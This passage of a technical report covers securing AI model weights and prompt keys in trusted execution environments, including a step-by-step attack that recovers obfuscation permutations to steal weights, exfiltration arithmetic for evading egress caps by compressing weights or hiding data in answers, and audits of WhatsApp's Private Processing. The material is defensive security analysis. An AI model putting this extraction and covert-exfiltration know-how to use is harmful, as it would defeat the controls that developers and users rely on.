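A tiny example shows why this is unsafe. Suppose that there is only one prepared vector, and that after shuffling it is always some multiple of $(1, 2, 4)$. The attacker controls the GPU and so can choose the $x$ that the TEE receives:

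1. The attacker sends $(0, 0, 0)$ and gets back pure noise, such as $(3, 6, 12)$. This reveals the pattern.
2. The attacker sends $(1, 0, 0)$ and gets back $(2, 5, 8)$, which is the shuffled 1 plus noise.
3. The attacker tries removing the 1 from each position. Only the second position leaves a multiple of the pattern, $(2, 4, 8)$. The permutation therefore moves the first number to second place.

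The same test for the other positions reveals the whole permutation. With ten prepared vectors, the attacker needs about ten samples of pure noise to learn the pattern, then one query for each position:

| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
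| LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so at this rate the attack would take a little over three hours, plus some time for a second, smaller permutation in each layer. The attacker then has an exact copy that needs no TEE. In the test, the copy scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

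Saini and colleagues tried two obvious repairs. Preparing more noise vectors lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number. Using a random selection of the vectors each time forced the attacker to collect more samples, but the attack still always succeeded. They used a related method against Soter, which hides test questions among the GPU's work to catch tampering. The tests are also built from ten fixed components, so an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

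They attacked their own simulations of these systems rather than a commercial product. Soter does use a fixed set of ingredients, but for TransLinkGuard they assumed a builder would need this shortcut to get a usable speed. The speed measurements make that assumption reasonable. Anyone offered a product of this kind should ask whether it makes completely new noise for every calculation and, if so, how it runs at a normal speed.

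## What a stolen key allows, and how to limit the damage

None of these defences makes theft impossible, so the rented server's owner also has to plan for losing a key. A long residence time gives a thief more chances to copy a key, but the harm depends on how long the key stays valid and how many machines and people rely on it.

### What each key gives a thief

Suppose a thief copies one key on day 12 of the server's thirty days and then loses access to the server.

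| Stolen key | Material from before the theft | Material from after the theft | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights key | Decrypts any encrypted copy of the model that the thief can find | The same, plus later versions encrypted with the same key | Every disk and backup with such a copy |
| Request key that decrypts prompts directly | Decrypts recorded prompts | Decrypts new prompts until users switch to another key | Every server that shares the key |
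| Request key that only proves the server's identity | Nothing, if the server has erased its temporary keys | Lets the thief pose as the server | Every user who accepts the key |
| Session key | Decrypts recorded traffic on part of the GPU link, perhaps including the weights | Decrypts new recordings until the driver replaces the key | One machine |
| Response-signing key | Signs false answers with old dates | Signs false answers with new dates | Every user who accepts the key |
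| Processor attestation key | Decrypts nothing directly | Signs false reports that may persuade brokers to release keys and users to send prompts | Every broker and user who accepts that processor |
| GPU attestation key | Decrypts nothing directly | Signs false GPU reports | Every verifier that accepts that GPU |

The processor's attestation key can be misused most widely, because a thief can use it to present false reports to one broker after another. Researchers have extracted such a key from an Intel processor by recording its memory traffic. A GPU's attestation key is less useful to a thief by itself, since a broker that checks both chips also requires an acceptable report from the processor.

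How much a stolen key exposes also depends on the owner's choices. If many machines share a key, as the Secret network's validators did, a thief has to compromise only one of them to get it.

### Why limits on outbound traffic do not protect keys

It is much easier to get a key out of a data centre than a model. Suppose an intruder can send out 1 kilobyte a second without attracting attention. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and a large model's weights might take up 1 terabyte:

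$$\frac{32}{1{,}000} = 0.032 \text{ seconds} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{12}}{1{,}000} = 10^9 \text{ seconds} \approx 32 \text{ years}$$

AI developers have started to use the size of the weights as a defence. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that leaves the inference servers, so that even an attacker who controlled them could not get the weights out. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed.

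Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this race into a formula. They assume that the defender has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the theft each day. If the theft takes $T$ days, the thief finishes undetected with probability $(1-p)^T$. With an illustrative $p$ of 1%, the results at 1 kilobyte a second are:

| What the thief sends | Time | Chance of finishing undetected |
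|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte key | 0.03 seconds | Almost 100% |
| 1 TB of weights | 32 years | Effectively zero |
| The same weights, compressed 14-fold | 2.3 years | 0.02% |
| The same weights, compressed 160-fold | 72 days | 48% |

The table includes compressed rows because a thief doesn't need a model that runs well immediately. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired the damage with further training. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The 160-fold figure is a projection for a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how much compression changed that model's weights, but did not show that the model still worked. A thief would also gain less from compression if the server already stored its weights in 4 or 8 bits.

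A busy public service can't limit its traffic to 1 kilobyte a second. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model. If so, capping traffic at its normal level would delay a thief by only a day. Another participant objected that somebody would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would therefore hide the weights in answers that look normal.

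Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, try to detect data hidden in a model's answers. A separate trusted server repeats the model's calculations with the same random seed and checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen each word. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. But at 0.5%, a 32-byte key would still fit in 6.4 kilobytes of answers, or roughly a thousand words.

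A developer can also shrink the legitimate traffic and lower the cap on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes an answer and improves it by sending ten yes-or-no questions to a large model, so only ten bits per answer have to leave the large model's server. Depending on the benchmark, the small model fixed between 7% and 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and the large model had got right, though it also fixed many of them without help. An intruder who controlled those ten bits could send out a 256-bit key in 26 answers.

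*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, includes a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data. It specifies that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other controls are needed otherwise. A key is smaller than most single answers, so it needs those other controls. The draft also requires AI chips to keep their keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot access.

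### The encrypted file matters too

A stolen weights key is useless without the encrypted weights file. The file is as large as the model, so a traffic cap also protects it as long as every copy is behind the cap. If an outside hacker gets the key but cannot find a copy, the 32-year calculation still applies.

The operator of the rented server already has the encrypted file on its own disk and needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it. Anyone who has copied the file from a download server or a backup also needs only the key.

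Encryption can tempt an owner to treat the file as harmless and store it in less secure places. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between secure sites to go on encrypted physical media, which would bypass the traffic cap. Anyone who stole such a disk would need only its key to read it. An owner should therefore restrict and log access to the encrypted file, and delete copies that nobody needs.

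### Forward secrecy for prompts

*Forward secrecy* prevents a thief from using a server's stolen long-term key to decrypt connections that have already ended. TLS 1.3, the current version, normally provides this through the same kind of Diffie-Hellman exchange that the CVM and GPU use. For each connection, the user generates a new secret $a$ and the server generates a new secret $b$. The server signs the exchange with its long-term request key to prove that it sent $bP$. When the connection closes, both ends erase $a$, $b$ and the encryption keys they derived from $abP$.

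The request key is used only for signing, so a thief who has it and a recording of the messages still cannot calculate the shared secret $abP$. This protection depends on erasing $b$. If the connection is still open, or if a crash dump has preserved $b$, the thief can decrypt the recording.

Forward secrecy does not protect future connections that the thief can intercept, because the thief can use the request key to pose as the server, choose a new $b$ and read whatever the user sends. TLS 1.3 also lets a returning user send data in the first message, before the new key exchange has finished. Forward secrecy does not cover this early data, so the server should not accept prompts in it.

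Some systems instead have users encrypt each prompt to a public key that the server publishes. This saves a round trip and lets prompts pass through intermediaries that cannot read them. But the server uses the same private key every time, so a thief who records 30 days of encrypted prompts and then steals the key can read them all. If the server creates a new key every day and erases the old one, the same theft exposes only one day of prompts.

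### Why a theft makes old signatures doubtful

Suppose a user has a signed receipt for an answer the server gave on day 5, and a thief copies the response-signing key on day 12. The thief can then forge a receipt, date it day 5, and sign it. Checking the signature won't distinguish the forgery from the genuine receipt, so once the theft is known, both are doubtful. A dishonest operator could also claim that an embarrassing genuine answer was forged.

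Independent evidence of when a receipt existed can settle the question. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a design that keeps such evidence for AI companies' use of licensed content. Because a company could backdate its own records, a central broker notes when each one arrives and flags long delays. The broker also keeps an append-only ledger of licence transactions. It combines the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the signed root, so anyone who has saved an old root can detect later changes to the entries it covers.

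The rented server could send hashes of its receipts to an outside log of this kind. If the log published a root on day 6 that covered the user's receipt, the user could prove the receipt existed before the theft on day 12. This helps only if investigators can establish when the theft happened. The user also has to trust the log not to insert backdated entries before it publishes a root.

### Forward-secure signatures

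In 1999 Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a signature scheme that prevents someone who steals a private key from forging signatures for earlier dates. The scheme divides time into periods, such as days, and every signature includes its period number. At the end of each period, the signer calculates the next private key from the current one, then erases the current one. The public key stays the same.

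The calculation has to be easy forwards and infeasible backwards. In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the signer squares secret numbers modulo $N$, the product of two large primes that nobody keeps. With $N = 77$ and a starting value of 2, one such number develops like this:

$$2 \rightarrow 4 \rightarrow 16 \rightarrow 25 \rightarrow 9$$

The fourth value is 25 because $16^2 = 256$, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. A thief who steals 16 can calculate 25 and 9. To get back to 4, the thief would have to find a square root modulo $N$, which for numbers of realistic size is as hard as finding the two prime factors of $N$.

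The scheme guarantees that an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of their choice, and then steals the private key for period $b$, cannot feasibly create a valid signature on a new message for any period before $b$. The proof assumes that factoring $N$ is infeasible and treats the hash function as perfectly random. The scheme does not protect period $b$ or later periods, since the thief can update the key just as the signer does.

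The server also has to move to the next period on time. The host may control the guest's clock, and a host that held it at day 5 could keep the day-5 key in memory until day 12. The server should therefore get the time from a source the host cannot alter.

### Key-insulated signatures

Yevgeniy Dodis, Jonathan Katz, Shouhuai Xu and Moti Yung introduced *key-insulated* cryptography in 2002 and extended it to signatures the following year. Their schemes also protect later periods. A separate, well-protected device holds a master secret and helps the server update its key at the start of each period. The server then signs alone until the next update.

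In a $(t, N)$-key-insulated scheme with $N$ periods, an attacker who steals the server's keys for up to $t$ periods still cannot feasibly forge a signature for any other period. In a *strong* scheme, an attacker who breaks into only the separate device cannot forge any signatures either. An attacker who breaks into both the device and the server can forge signatures for every period.

If a thief steals the server's day-12 key and nothing else, the types of signature compare as follows:

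| Type of signature | Can the thief forge day 5? | Day 12? | Day 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with one key for thirty days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward-secure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key-insulated | No | Yes | No |

The separate device does one small job a day, so it can be much slower than a hardware security module that signs every answer. But a thief who steals the day's key can sign any number of false answers for that day, whereas the security module would limit and log them.

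The rented server can get a similar result with ordinary signatures. Each day it would create a new response-signing key, have the hardware attest the public key together with the date, and erase the previous private key. A thief with only the day-12 key could not obtain a hardware report for day 20, but an intruder still on the server could, as could someone who had stolen the processor's attestation key.

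Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects signed receipts because they are statements by the party that users want to check. Song's system instead produces a mathematical proof that the provider has a record of suitable calculations by the promised model, so users don't have to trust a signing key or the hardware. But one proof for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the work. The system is not yet practical enough to replace signing every answer from a large model.

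### Replacing keys and re-encrypting the weights

Replacing keys regularly, called *key rotation*, limits what a thief gets even if nobody notices the theft. The server has to erase the old private key, and users have to stop accepting the old public key. If users still accept it, a stolen private key keeps working, as Microsoft's did.

Replacing the weights key is more complicated, because the old key still opens old copies of the file. The effect depends on what the thief steals first:

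- If the thief has the key but not the file, the owner can encrypt the model with a new key and delete every old copy of the file. The stolen key then has nothing to open.
- If the thief has the file but not the key, the owner has to destroy the old key. Suppose the thief copies the file in January. In February the owner re-encrypts the model and erases the old key from the servers, the broker and all backups. A thief who breaks into the server in March finds only the new key, which does not open the January file.
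- If the thief has both, the thief has the model, and new keys cannot take it back.

Regular re-encryption is therefore a good defence against attackers who collect encrypted weights and wait for a key. It also takes little computation. A modern processor core can encrypt several gigabytes a second with AES, so a terabyte takes minutes if the disks are fast enough. Sending the new file to every server may take much longer.

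Owners should check whether automatic rotation in their key-management service replaces the key that encrypts the weights. Many services encrypt this data key with a wrapping key, as Key Locker does, and automatic rotation often replaces only the wrapping key. A stolen copy of the weights key then still decrypts the weights.

### Separate keys for machines and customers

Suppose the company runs its model on a hundred rented servers. If they all share a request key, one theft exposes every server's users. If each server has its own key, one theft exposes about one user in a hundred, assuming the servers are equally busy. With separate response-signing keys, the company can also identify which server's key was used to forge a receipt, and withdraw that key without disturbing the other servers.

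Giving each server its own key for the model weights helps less, because every server has the same model and a thief who decrypts one copy does not need the other 99. It does mean that a stolen key decrypts only one file, so the thief has to obtain that particular file. The company would have to encrypt and store a hundred versions, or 100 terabytes for a 1-terabyte model. Separate keys are much more useful if each customer has a differently trained model, since a theft from one customer does not expose another's model.

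### Revocation depends on detecting the theft

A public key often comes with a *certificate*, a signed statement that names the key's owner and gives an expiry date. If the owner learns that the matching private key was stolen, the organisation that issued the certificate can *revoke* the certificate by adding it to a published list. Verifiers that check the list then reject the key. But some verifiers download the list only occasionally, or accept the certificate if they cannot reach the list.

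Let $t_s$ be the time of the theft, $t_e$ the time the certificate expires, $t_d$ the time somebody discovers the theft, and $\delta$ the delay before verifiers learn of the revocation. The stolen key works for

$$\min(t_e,\; t_d + \delta) - t_s$$

Suppose a thief steals the key on day 12, the owner discovers the theft on day 72, and the revocation takes two days to reach everyone. If the certificate lasts a year from day 0, the thief can use the key for 62 days, or for 353 days if nobody discovers the theft. With a new key and certificate every day, the thief can use the stolen key for at most a day in either case.

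Copying a key leaves the original intact, so the server continues to work normally, and there may be no record of the copying. The best chance of detecting the theft is usually when the thief uses the key, and how good that chance is depends on the type of key.

A thief has to send a forgery to someone for it to work, so forgeries can leave evidence. The US State Department, a victim of the Microsoft key theft, discovered the intrusion by noticing unusual access to its email. If users of the rented server accepted only receipts in a public log, a thief would have to put forged receipts there too. The owner could then look for receipts that the server never issued.

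A thief with recorded prompts and the request key can decrypt them offline without leaving any evidence. Because the owner may never find out, revocation is a poor defence for decryption keys, and the owner has to rely on forward secrecy and regular key replacement instead. A stolen model may eventually reappear in public. Brown and colleagues found that hidden watermarks in the weights are an efficient and reasonably robust way to identify it, but by then the owner can only investigate how it got out.

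Whoever revokes a signing key must also decide what to do with the receipts it has already signed. In Aegon's version for phones, receipts that the broker verified before a revocation remain valid. This is fair to honest users, but it preserves any forgeries that the thief submitted between the theft and the revocation. A safer rule would reject all receipts that arrived after the estimated time of the theft, though some of those would be genuine.

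### Approved processors

Until Intel learns of a stolen attestation key and revokes it, a broker can reduce the danger by releasing keys only to processors on an approved list.

The list works because Intel's certificate ties each provisioning key to one processor's identifier, which *TEE Anchor* calls the *Chip ID*. An attacker with a stolen key cannot alter that certificate, so forged reports can still be traced to the processor the key came from.

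Chuang and colleagues describe such a list as a stricter alternative to checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing both. For the rented server, the model's owner would ask the operator for the Chip ID in advance and give it to the broker. The owner would then have to trust that the operator supplied the right ID and has kept the machine secure.

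### Proof of whose data centre a machine is in

A list is hard to maintain for thousands of machines that belong to other companies. Several newer systems let an organisation vouch for its own machines instead. TEE Anchor, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Japanese company Acompany, does this with ordinary certificates:

1. An administrator checks the manufacturer's certificate or a genuine attestation report and reads the Chip ID from it.
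2. The organisation puts the Chip ID in a certificate of its own and signs it.
3. When the machine asks for a key, the broker checks the attestation report as usual. It then checks the organisation's certificate and confirms that both contain the same Chip ID.

The designers used the Chip ID instead of attestation keys because those keys change with every security update, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel's SGX and TDX.

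*TEE Anchor* compares the design with several alternatives:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Which machines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines whose host has a physical or virtual TPM |
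| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations, by majority vote | Machines in the alliance's registry |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own signing key | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA |

DCEA takes about 300 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 550 with a physical one. TEE Anchor is much faster, but half a second matters little when a server receives its weights key once a month. A stronger argument for TEE Anchor is that the customer does not also have to trust a TPM, which has weaknesses of its own. The Arm result is less certain than the others because the researchers had to use an emulator.

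Proof of Cloud requires more of the people who register a machine, including visits by members to see the machine in person and radio tags that reveal tampering. These measures are expensive, but a customer does not have to rely on one company's word about its own building.

### Whom the customer has to trust again

Each of these methods requires some of the trust that confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. With VLEK or DCEA, the customer must trust the cloud provider to keep attackers away from its machines. Intel's endorsements require trust in the machine's owner, Proof of Cloud in a majority of the alliance, and TEE Anchor in whichever organisation signed the certificate.

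The operator is the obvious organisation to sign for the rented server. Its certificate would stop an outsider with a stolen key from posing as the operator's machine, but the operator could still put an interposer in the approved machine and extract its keys, since the Chip ID would be correct.

The model's owner could ask somebody else to vouch for the machine. If the operator rents space in another company's data centre, that company could register the processor and control who opens the server. This would help only if the operator's staff could not open it unsupervised, and the model's owner would then have to trust the data-centre company.

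An attacker could also steal a server's attestation key before the server is registered, by extracting it on the way to the data centre and then letting the delivery continue. The organisation would then register a genuine Chip ID whose key the attacker already has. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting the machine's attestation data on arrival, for which Intel provides a factory reset. If the operator later sells a server without revoking its certificate, the buyer can extract the attestation key at home and still appear to be in the data centre.

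## How confidential AI services handle their keys

Several companies now run AI models in TEEs for the public. They mainly promise that they cannot read users' prompts, whereas the rented server must also hide a model's weights from the machine's operator. Public documents about these services therefore contain much more about request keys than about weights keys.

The best-documented service is Meta's Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users ask a language model to summarise their messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta cannot normally read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that Meta also be unable to read them during AI processing.

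Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a similar service, Model Vault Encrypted, on machines dedicated to a single customer. Cohere's *Security Model* and *Confidential Computing Primer* describe the protections.

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes a reference design as advice for people building confidential AI services. The design does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

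| | Meta's Private Processing | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Reference design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In service | Product with public documentation | Design paper only |
| Where the request key is made | In the CVM | In the TEE | In the TEE, or in a key service that decrypts only for the TEE |
| Who can release a weights key | No weights key described; the summarising model was public | Not stated | A key service, after it checks attestation |
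| How often keys change | Identity key at each start; encryption keys for each connection | Not stated | The key pair that receives the weights key is temporary |
| Whether keys survive a restart | Identity key: no | Memory-encryption keys: no. Request key: not stated | Weights key: yes, if the key service is outside the TEE |
| What is attested | Boot software, kernel, launch settings and public key; the CVM checks its own GPU | Firmware, kernel, inference software, configuration and public key, plus the GPU | Boot process, operating system and inference program |
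| Who should be kept out | Outsiders and Meta's staff, including staff with physical access | Cohere, the cloud provider, other customers and network attackers | Anyone who controls the machine outside the TEE |
| Known limits | Advanced physical attacks on AMD processors; unknown hardware flaws | Side channels, "deep physical access" and traffic patterns | Some side channels, if the GPU has no protection of its own |

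"Not stated" means that neither of Cohere's two documents gives an answer. This is not evidence of a weakness, but a customer should ask.

Cohere's *Primer* says that keys are destroyed when the environment shuts down, but this refers to the keys that encrypt memory. A request key that exists only in that memory would also be lost. However, a service might save an encrypted copy of the request key so that customers can keep using the same public key after a restart. Cohere's documents don't make clear whether its service does this.

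The *Primer* also claims that memory dumps and cold-boot attacks yield nothing useful because data outside the processor is always encrypted. The TEE.fail researchers recovered keys by observing that kind of ciphertext on a running machine. Cohere lists power analysis and invasive chip probing as examples of physical attacks it may not stop, but a device on the memory bus is cheaper and easier to use than either.

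### Which request keys open old prompts

Cohere's customers encrypt their requests with Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol that sends requests through a relay to hide the sender's identity from the receiving server. OHTTP encrypts each request to a public key that the server has published. In Cohere's service, the matching private key is inside the TEE, so the relay and load balancer handle only ciphertext.

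The request key therefore decrypts prompts directly, without forward secrecy. Someone who stole a copy could decrypt old prompts, and the number would depend on how often Cohere replaces the key, unless the service has another layer of encryption that the two documents do not mention.

Meta also uses OHTTP, but only as an outer layer. A TLS connection with forward secrecy runs inside it, between the user's phone and a CVM. The CVM's long-lived request key only proves the server's identity, so it cannot decrypt recorded prompts.

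Apple and Microsoft described two other arrangements in 2024. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device encrypts each request to the public keys of particular servers. Each server's private key stays in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so an intruder in the main software could use the key but not copy it. In Microsoft's confidential inferencing, a central key service running in TEEs creates and periodically replaces the request keys, and sends the private keys to every inference server that passes attestation. Microsoft can therefore restart or add servers without giving users a new public key, but the same private key is readable on several machines.

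Replacing keys can create its own privacy problem. If Meta gave one user a unique public key, it could recognise that user's requests by the key, even though the relay hid the user's internet address. Auditors found that Meta could have done this. Phones now get the OHTTP key from Fastly, the network company that runs the relay, so Meta cannot easily give different users different keys.

### Where to keep the weights key

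Meta's auditors found that the summarising model was an open-weight version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Anyone could download it, so Meta had no reason to hide its weights. A second model, which checks the summaries, was private, but Meta owned both the model and the machines.

For an owner who does need to hide the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key service:

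1. **With the cloud provider that runs the model.** This is the most convenient option because the provider's key service may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE.
2. **On the model owner's own machine.** An intruder in the cloud account can no longer change the policy. The owner has to build a secure key service, check attestation reports correctly and protect the connection to the cloud.
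3. **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves the protected environment. The research organisation RAND requires this for models at its two highest security levels.

The third option can increase the key's residence time. Some TEEs have no secure permanent storage, so the key service would have to run all the time and keep the weights key in encrypted memory. On the rented server, that would increase the residence time from ten minutes to thirty days, and a restart would destroy the key.

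A key service that uses a wrapping key never releases the wrapping key itself. But in the reference design, the service sends the weights key to the trusted execution environment (TEE), where an intruder could copy it.

For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until the server needs the weights. The rented server needs its weights key for ten minutes a month, so the owner could turn on the service by hand for each planned restart. A hostile operator who restarted the machine at any other time would not receive the key.

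### One message through WhatsApp's Private Processing

Audits by two security companies contain enough detail to follow a prompt through Meta's system. They are Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) and NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a group chat:

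1. **The phone gets permission to use the service.** Meta gives it an anonymous credential, which limits how many requests the phone can make without revealing who sent them. Meta's credential service has a readable signing key, but that key cannot decrypt messages.
2. **The phone starts a TLS connection to the Orchestrator.** This is a CVM that coordinates the work. The phone creates a temporary private key for the connection, which is readable on the phone.
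3. **The phone wraps the connection in OHTTP.** Fastly's relay passes the data to Meta's gateway, which removes the outer layer. The gateway is not one of the protected machines, so its private key is readable outside a TEE. A thief with that key would find TLS data that is still encrypted.
4. **The Orchestrator proves its identity.** It uses a private key that it created when it started, and provides an attestation report covering the matching public key. The phone checks the report before sending any messages. The identity key and the connection's temporary keys are now readable in the Orchestrator's memory.
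5. **The Orchestrator decrypts the messages and passes them on.** It checks the attestation of a second CVM, which runs the summarising model, and opens another TLS connection. Temporary keys for this connection are readable in both CVMs. The second CVM also has its own identity key.
6. **The second CVM sends the messages to its GPU.** Session keys for this link are readable in the CVM and inside the GPU. The messages are in plaintext in both places.
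7. **A third CVM checks the summary.** It has its own identity key, temporary TLS keys, GPU and session keys.
8. **The Orchestrator encrypts the summary for the phone.** The connection then closes, and neither end needs its temporary keys any more. The identity keys remain in the three CVMs.

One request therefore depends on readable keys in three CVMs and two GPUs. An intruder in the Orchestrator or the summarising CVM could read the user's messages as they passed through, without stealing any key.

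The identity keys last longest. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that a CVM creates a new identity key each time it starts, so a CVM that rarely restarts might keep the same key for a long time. The Orchestrator also passes its private key into a container, which is software that runs separately from other programs in the CVM. This could leave copies of the key in more than one place.

The NCC team reported 21 findings, including that the CVM stored this key in readable form and that the key's certificate lasted too long. Meta fixed 16 of the 21. The other five were low-risk or informational, so if either key problem remained, the auditors did not consider it serious.

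### What the WhatsApp auditors found

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the source code and running machines in February 2025, before Meta launched the service. They reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. By the end of the review, Meta had fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four.

These findings have the most bearing on keys:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Phones accepted old attestation reports | Fixed |
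| Phones trusted the firmware version in the report without checking AMD's certificate | Fixed |
| Host-supplied settings could run code in the CVM | Fixed |
| Host-supplied hardware tables could change guest memory | Fixed |
| CVMs did not check their GPUs' attestation | Fixed, with revocation checks still planned |
| Phones accepted any genuine AMD processor | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the CVM software to check it | Partly fixed |
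| Cryptography libraries had known flaws | Partly fixed: Meta updated one library but not OpenSSL |
| Memory access during tokenization could reveal prompts | Not fixed |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded connections | Not fixed |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states near the start that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that had compromised the privacy model, but the audit lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly resolved. The audit's executive summary also describes one low-severity issue with the file structure of model weights and prompts as resolved, although the detailed results mark it as unresolved.

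Meta's confidential virtual machines (CVMs) use OpenSSL for private-key operations. Meta kept an older version because the latest one was much slower and the company knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw that remained. Hess and colleagues found no known flaw that would reveal a key, but they advised Meta to keep watching for side channels because CVMs are particularly sensitive to them.

#### Old reports

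The Orchestrator's attestation report originally contained a hash of its public key but nothing from the user's phone. The server, or a thief, could therefore reuse the same report for any number of connections.

Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could have exploited this without access to the production machines. They could have bought an AMD server, run Meta's genuine software on it, and used a physical attack to extract the private key. With the key and its report, they could then have intercepted users' connections on an ordinary computer inside Meta's network. A single extraction would have given them lasting access to new messages.

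Meta now includes the random number from the phone's TLS handshake in each attestation report. The phone checks for this number, so a report made for an earlier connection fails.

Sardar and colleagues found that, in Meta's design, someone with a stolen identity key could still relay fresh reports while the original server was running. The key would become useless when the server restarted with a new one. Trail of Bits now recommends tying each report to a value derived from the whole handshake.

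Hess and colleagues also suggested certificates that last only about an hour, so that a stolen identity key would soon become useless even if the server kept running.

#### Code and settings loaded after measurement

Meta's host gave each CVM a disk image containing settings, certificates and other files, but the attestation measurement did not cover this image. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. A malicious host could use one of these variables to load its own code with full privileges, and the CVM would still pass attestation. That code could read every key in the CVM's memory.

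Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits the characters and length of their values. This makes the settings safer even though they remain outside the measurement.

Another problem was in the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the guest runs as it starts. The auditors showed that a host-supplied table could write a value to a chosen address in the guest's memory. Meta's new boot software checks the tables against an expected hash, and the attestation measurement covers that hash.

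The auditors also found a script that followed links when it copied files from the disk image. A hostile host could have used it to copy TLS private keys to a place where they might end up in logs. Meta fixed this as well.

Genuine software can also become unsafe over time. Both audits found that phones would accept an old CVM image indefinitely, even after researchers had discovered a vulnerability in it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a proof that each approved image is in a public log, and phones now reject these proofs after three weeks. An attacker might still be able to use a vulnerable image during those three weeks.

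#### Accepting any AMD processor

Before the audit, phones running WhatsApp did not check which AMD processor had signed a report. Attestation keys from some compromised processors are freely available online, and AMD continues to issue seven-year certificates for these processors. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD's revocation lists do not cover the certificates of individual processors.

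Someone who forged a report with one of these keys would still have to intercept connections after Meta's gateway. This makes the attack harder for an outsider but not for a Meta employee who can redirect internal traffic.

AMD derives a processor's attestation key from a built-in secret and the versions of its firmware. Checking the version in AMD's certificate should stop someone who has an old firmware's key from claiming to run newer firmware. The check doesn't help on some older processors, because researchers have extracted the secret needed to derive keys for future versions too. Hess and colleagues recommended Zen 4 or later processors.

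Meta now records each machine's hardware identifier when it first adds the machine, and looks for unexpected changes. It also publishes a hash of each approved processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. The auditors rated these measures a partial fix because they do not prove where a processor came from or whether anyone tampered with it before Meta added it.

Meta considers the log sufficient for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each host's identity. The auditors' account of the fix leaves unclear whether phones refuse a processor missing from the log. If they don't, the log could help investigators discover an attack but would not prevent one.

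The NCC team considered physical attacks improbable, provided that Meta checked device identifiers. Hess and colleagues recommended guarding against them with locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals, and switches that cut the power if someone opens a machine. The second approach seems more appropriate for this service, because Meta promises to protect messages even from employees with physical access.

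### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones use larger models in Google's data centres while aiming for the same privacy as processing on the phone. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs, so the details of NVIDIA's session keys don't apply to it.

Google says in its technical brief that an external auditor checked the design for the first release, and that it plans to add more attestation so that outsiders can verify the system themselves. At launch, users therefore had to rely more on the auditor's judgement than they would with a system they could fully check themselves.

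NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the audit, which began in spring 2025 with an architecture review and continued with a detailed review of selected components. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) considers its coverage reasonable but notes limitations for several components, including two that matter for keys: the attestation and encryption between the front-end and model servers, and the handling of crash dumps.

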